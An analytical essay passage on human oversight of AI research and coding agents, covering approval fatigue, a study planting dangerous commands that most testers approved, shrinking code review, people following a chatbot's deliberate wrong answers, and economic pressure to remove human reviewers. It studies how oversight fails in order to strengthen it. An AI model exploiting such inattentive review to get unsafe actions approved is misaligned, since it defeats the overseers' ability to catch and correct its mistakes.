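OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried to measure how much of their own research AI does. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had intervened in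 more than half of the agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours, counting only tasks that succeeded.

Anthropic said the same month, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision. The figure is for August 2026, up from below 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and these models may overstate how much a model contributed.

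An AI can also do most of the work without leading it. In June, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in May. But an AI can write nearly all the code for an experiment that a person designed.

The share of research that Claude leads depends on what is counted. Suppose Claude leads 26 projects that take a day each, while people lead 74 that take 20 days each. Claude then leads 26% of the projects but less than 2% of the working days. Neither percentage accounts for the possibility that a few early choices about what to study may matter more than everything that follows.

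These measures are consistent with the two rejected papers, because a system can do well on tasks that people have defined clearly and still do badly when it has to decide what experiment would be convincing.

### The cases compared

The table shows who made each decision in the cases with the fullest record.

| Case | Question | Approach | Key idea | Checks | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
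| Homogenization proof | Mathematicians | Mathematicians divided the problem; AI chose some methods | Shared | AI checkers, then mathematicians | Mathematicians |
| Lackenby's finite groups | Lackenby, from an existing list of problems | AI | AI; Lackenby filled the gap | AI reviewers and Lackenby | Lackenby |
| AlphaEvolve experiments | Mathematicians, who revised it as they went | AI, within an evaluation function they approved | Mostly AI | Evaluation function, then mathematicians | Mathematicians |
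| Loops through a cube, odd m | Knuth | AI | AI | AI and Stappers tested; Knuth proved | AI found a rule; Stappers ended the later search |
| Eigenweights | Mathematicians | AI | AI | AI checker, then mathematicians | AI checker, within a fixed limit |
| Lee and Seo's molecules | Lee and Seo | AI | AI, with some human proofs | Lee and Seo | Lee and Seo |
| Two AI research papers | The original authors | AI | AI | AI reviewers, then the original authors | AI, after people extended the deadline |

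People chose the question in every case, though the AI sometimes helped reword it. The AI often chose the approach and had the main idea. People also took part in the checks each time, usually with expert knowledge of the subject.

### Did the work need a human?

The table doesn't show whether anyone else could have made the same decision. A result the AI reached without human input may come from a system that usually needs help. Suppose an AI working alone solves 1% of open problems, and 500 mathematicians each give it one. About five of them can report an unaided success, but the next mathematician to try still has only a 1% chance. On the Erdős problems, Aletheia produced new solutions for four out of 700, or about 0.6%. Feng and colleagues say that successes on research problems were rare.

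The opposite mistake is to assume that the AI needed the help it got, since nobody reran these projects without the human. Lackenby filled a gap in a proof, but the system might have filled it on another attempt. Claude might have found the rule for the loops without reminders, or it might have lost its notes and repeated the same failures.

The homogenization proof comes closest to such a comparison, because AIM tried the problem alone and failed before anyone helped. But the help came with many more attempts, which may explain some of the improvement. A better test would run the same problem several times with human help and several times without, allowing the same amount of computing each time.

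Researchers could also test a single decision by repeating the experiment on personas and letting one of the paper's authors speak to the agent for ten minutes at the fifth hour, just before it settles on its approach. If the resulting papers improved a great deal, the agent had mainly lacked judgement at that point. Otherwise, it needed help throughout or a different kind of help.

Any answer about who does what would apply only to the systems tested. Claude Opus 4.6 got stuck on the even cubes, but days later other models produced a construction and a proof. A researcher who concluded from the first attempt that the problem needed a human mathematician would soon have been proved wrong.

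People may still need to tell better AI systems what they want. On the Erdős problems, Aletheia gave 50 answers that were technically correct but relied on readings of the questions that Erdős didn't intend. These readings often made the answers trivial. The mathematicians who rejected them had to know what Erdős was asking, but they didn't have to be better at proofs than the AI.

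## When does human approval become a rubber stamp?

Most of the experts who checked the proofs and papers above knew the subject well and cared about the answer. Other people who approve an AI's work have less time and less reason to look closely. A programmer who uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, may have to allow or refuse dozens or hundreds of commands a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

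A person rubber-stamps a plan when they would have approved it whether or not it was good. The 97% figure doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous, and two programmers each reject 30 of the 1,000.

| | Dangerous commands rejected | Harmless commands rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful programmer | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
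| Programmer who rejects at random | 0.3 of 10, on average | 29.7 of 990 | 97% |

An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate and described "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. The later figure could be higher because users are more tired, the commands are safer, or Anthropic counted differently.

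Users reject plans much more often than commands. When Claude presents a plan before starting work, they reject it 39% of the time. They probably read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Someone may reject a safe plan because she wanted a different feature.

### Planting a mistake

The most direct way to test whether reviewers are paying attention is to show them something they should reject. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a normal request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage.

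Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was comparing the testers with an automated check that it calls auto mode, which blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers rejected only six that it had allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, hardly more than the check alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed. They caught only six, which suggests that both tended to miss the same commands.

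Anthropic published this study to support a change to its own product, and the testers weren't risking projects of their own. A programmer whose company's database is at risk may check more carefully. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

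A battery laboratory could run a small version of this test. Now and then, a colleague adds a recipe with a known fault to the assistant's list, records whether the researcher rejects it, and withdraws it before anyone mixes it. The fault has to resemble the mistakes the assistant makes, because an absurd recipe only tests whether the researcher is paying any attention. Testing too often will make her read more carefully than usual, but the colleague will need a long time to get a reliable figure if he tests rarely. If she catches 16 of 20 planted faults, her true detection rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%.

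### Rereading, timing and explaining

Planted faults only test whether a reviewer catches the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to plant. To look for other kinds, the laboratory can give a second person a random sample of the researcher's old decisions and much more time to study them, without telling him which plans she approved. If the sample includes 100 plans she approved and he would reject 12 of them, she is probably approving many bad plans. If he would reject none, she may still be making mistakes. He may share her blind spots, or the sample may happen to contain no wrong approvals, which would occur about 5% of the time if 3% of her approvals were wrong.

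The time a reviewer takes to approve a plan can expose the worst cases of rubber-stamping. At 240 words a minute, a 1,200-word plan takes five minutes to read, so an approval after 20 seconds means she skipped most of it. A long delay is much weaker evidence that she read it, since she may have been answering email. A more informative check is whether she spends longer on unfamiliar or dangerous plans than on routine ones.

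If she writes down her predictions before each experiment, as suggested earlier, the results will also show how well she understood the plan. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a stricter test of understanding for companies that use AI to build AI:

1. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model.
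2. The people responsible come to a meeting at short notice. They explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, without an AI's help in answering.
3. The auditor judges what they understood when they accepted the work, not what they have learned since.
4. If they fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they have fixed the problem.

At least one person must understand each important part of the work, but nobody has to understand all of it. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does either, because researchers in general can't do that yet.

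Random audits detect widespread failure much better than rare failure. If a share f of projects would fail, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 gives the company a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it needs to audit 90 for the same chance.

Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried this at an AI company. It also can't replace planted mistakes, because a person can understand a flawed plan and still approve it to meet a deadline.

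### Twice the code, about as much careful review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

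The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. They were more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

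The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The percentages show only part of what happened, because the total was growing. The table combines the shares with the total, assuming that both start from about the same months.

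| What a human reviewer did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |
| Total pull requests | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, roughly in proportion to the increase in reviewers. He and colleagues found that the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while silent approvals per reviewer doubled. So people did about as much careful reviewing as before AI, and nearly all the extra code was merged with a silent approval or no human review. A silent approval isn't necessarily careless, since good code may need no comment.

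The usual signs of trouble didn't appear. The share of pull requests that developers merged dropped only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code.

These figures are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they are little evidence of whether the approvals were sound. The merge rate depends on the reviewers' own decisions, so it would stay high if they approved everything. Developers undo a change only after someone notices a fault, and people may notice fewer faults when they read less of the code. The figures also don't capture slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human review may never have prevented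 many of the faults that show up in these figures.

He and colleagues found evidence against simple rubber-stamping. When they compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging, though some of that time may have been spent waiting in a queue. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) similarly found that work by four of the five AI coding agents it studied drew more comments than human work, although all five agents' work was merged faster. Reviewers don't seem to trust code more just because an AI wrote it, but at the company He and colleagues studied, they had too much of it to read.

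Reviewers of public software projects are also stretched. Bodkin and colleagues examined AI projects from 224 organizations and counted human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with traces of AI use and to 46% for other changes, some of which may have involved AI that left no trace. Longer changes can lower the rate even if reviewers read just as carefully, but such a large fall suggests that they are paying less attention to each line.

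### Following a wrong answer

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combines the results of more than a hundred experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, and to do better than both when the person was better than the AI. It also did worse on tasks that involved choosing between options than on tasks that involved creating something. Both findings bear on approval, because approving a plan is a choice between options and people most want advice from an AI that is better than they are.

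Most of those experiments used AI from before today's chatbots. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave puzzles with a tempting wrong answer to people who could consult a chatbot. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and 238 could ask a chatbot whenever they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short explanation. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles.

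| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those without it (77% on average, compared with 65%), and their confidence didn't drop significantly when it gave them more wrong answers.

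The 79.8% figure exaggerates how many mistakes the chatbot caused, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. That comparison includes people who never opened the chat, so the effect on those who did was probably larger, perhaps 27 percentage points if the others were unaffected.

The same figures show that these people were a weak filter. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and people treat its answers as they did here. By the earlier formula for reviewers, 8.7% of the answers they adopt will be wrong, compared with 10% if they adopted every answer, and they will also reject some correct answers.

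But giving in to the chatbot can still be a good bet. If it is right with probability r, the expected accuracy of people who have access to it is

71.0r + 31.5(1 − r) per cent,

which is higher than 45.8% whenever r is above about 36%. If r is 95%, they get about 69% right. That is much better than people alone but much worse than the chatbot, which is the pattern that Vaccaro and her colleagues found. People might behave differently with a more reliable chatbot, so this is only an illustration.

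In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but did not clearly change how readily they followed the AI's wrong answers. In the third, people were paid for correct answers and told after each puzzle whether they were right. They followed wrong answers less often, but still did so. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers, and people who trusted AI more followed more of them.

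The experiments used short puzzles unrelated to the participants' work. A battery chemist knows far more about electrolytes than most people know about trick questions, and she can test a recipe before she uses it. The experiments are a better guide to how she will treat plans from a neighbouring field, where she has to rely mostly on the assistant's explanation, than to how she will treat plans from her own.

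People may also hand over personal judgements, not just puzzles. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used AI to search a large sample of conversations with Claude for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the rate was higher when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. They couldn't see what happened to users afterwards. But users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, so a reviewer's satisfaction with an assistant is poor evidence that she is still using her own judgement.

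### What it costs to wait for a person

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that people will remove the human even if the human is useful. An AI that acts by itself doesn't have to wait for a slow and expensive person, so whoever uses one has an economic advantage. It also becomes more intelligent, because it can learn to choose which data to collect, which tools to use and how long to think about each problem. In the battery laboratory, an assistant that can pick the next mixture at midnight learns from it by morning, instead of waiting for the researcher to arrive and give permission. Branwen concludes that a world in which everyone uses AIs that only advise is unstable, because anyone who switches to an agent will outcompete the others.

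Amdahl's law shows how large the economic pressure can be. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the remaining part allows. If human work took a share h of the original time, and AI makes everything else s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Suppose a project took 100 days, 10 of which people spent making decisions. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 10 + 9 = 19 days. Even if AI does that work instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so it can never be more than ten times faster.

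| Speed-up of everything else | Human work was 10% | Human work was 2% | No human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 8.5 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 34 times | 100 times |
| No limit | 10 times | 50 times | No limit |

The pressure to remove the human grows as the AI gets faster. When the AI does its part ten times faster, removing the human makes the whole project almost twice as fast, and when the AI does its part 100 times faster, removing the human makes the project about 11 times as fast.

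Inattentive reviewing adds to the pressure, because a company loses little by removing a reviewer who misses most bad commands. Suppose one command in 1,000 would destroy ten hours of work, which is 36,000 seconds. A programmer who catches 90% of such commands saves 32 seconds of work per request on average, so reading each request for ten seconds is worthwhile. A programmer who catches 5%, like the testers late in their sessions, saves less than two seconds per request, so even a quick click may take more time than it saves.

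Some people already let AI work with less human review. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests entirely. Among its business customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though they may have been more productive to begin with. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." The software company that He and colleagues studied kept pace by letting work bypass its human reviewers, not by making them faster.

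Branwen's argument is strongest where acting faster gives a competitive advantage and mistakes do little harm. A battery maker loses more by recalling a million cells than by spending another week on review, and a customer or regulator may insist on the review anyway. Competition also doesn't determine which decisions people give up first.

### Fewer decisions, in better places

Amdahl's formula treats the human share as fixed, but people can reduce it without eliminating it. If the researcher's decisions take only two of the original 100 days, the maximum speedup rises from 10 times to 50 times. She can also work in parallel with the assistant, reading the next plan while it tests an approved recipe. Her reading then causes no delay unless the assistant runs out of approved work.

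A person working with an AI assistant can keep much of her control over the work if she still makes the decisions that set the goal, because her approval of the 60th routine measurement probably changes nothing.

Users of one product rejected 3% of commands but 39% of plans, which suggests that people do push back when they see something large enough to have an opinion about. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between a user's message and the point where it stops.

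Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users don't always interrupt to correct a mistake. About a third of all interruptions supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct Claude in only about 3% of turns. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correcting. The study covered only people who had signed up in the previous five months, so anyone with 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user and may have differed from the others from the start.

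One engineer describes a similar division of labour in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. He lets Claude write all his code without approving each step, but when it reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he goes back to checking each step himself. The distinction is sensible because a mistake in a review affects other people, though this is only one customer's account, published on the vendor's website.

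Other evidence suggests people don't reliably put their attention where it matters. In data from companies that build products on Claude, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. The lower rate might be harmless if people had approved the overall plan for the complex tasks, but the data can't show whether they had.

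*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in public software projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little previous involvement in the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. A project that used its reviewers' time well would probably give these contributors more scrutiny than core members.

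A better rule might be to send people only the actions that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's data, about 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A reviewer with 1,000 seconds for 1,000 actions has one second for each, but if she reviews only the eight irreversible ones, she has about two minutes for each. But harm can also build up through many steps that are each reversible, such as small changes to a recipe that gradually make the cell more likely to catch fire, so she would have to review the overall plan as well.

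Someone also has to pick out the eight actions. If an automated filter does it, she never sees what it misses, so she can't catch those mistakes however carefully she reads. The filter in the planted-command experiment missed 11% of the dangerous commands, even though the danger was clear. A laboratory that relies on such a filter should plant its test mistakes among all 1,000 actions, not just the eight that reach her, and count how many get past both the filter and her.

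The same method could test whether fewer decisions are better. Two groups of reviewers would get the same total time and the same planted faults. One group would approve 50 separate steps, while the other would review the whole plan once at the start and once in the middle. Researchers would then count the faults that survive and compare each result with what the reviewers said they wanted. The 39% rejection rate suggests that reviewers of whole plans would object more often, but nobody in these studies planted faults in plans to see whether people object to the faulty ones.
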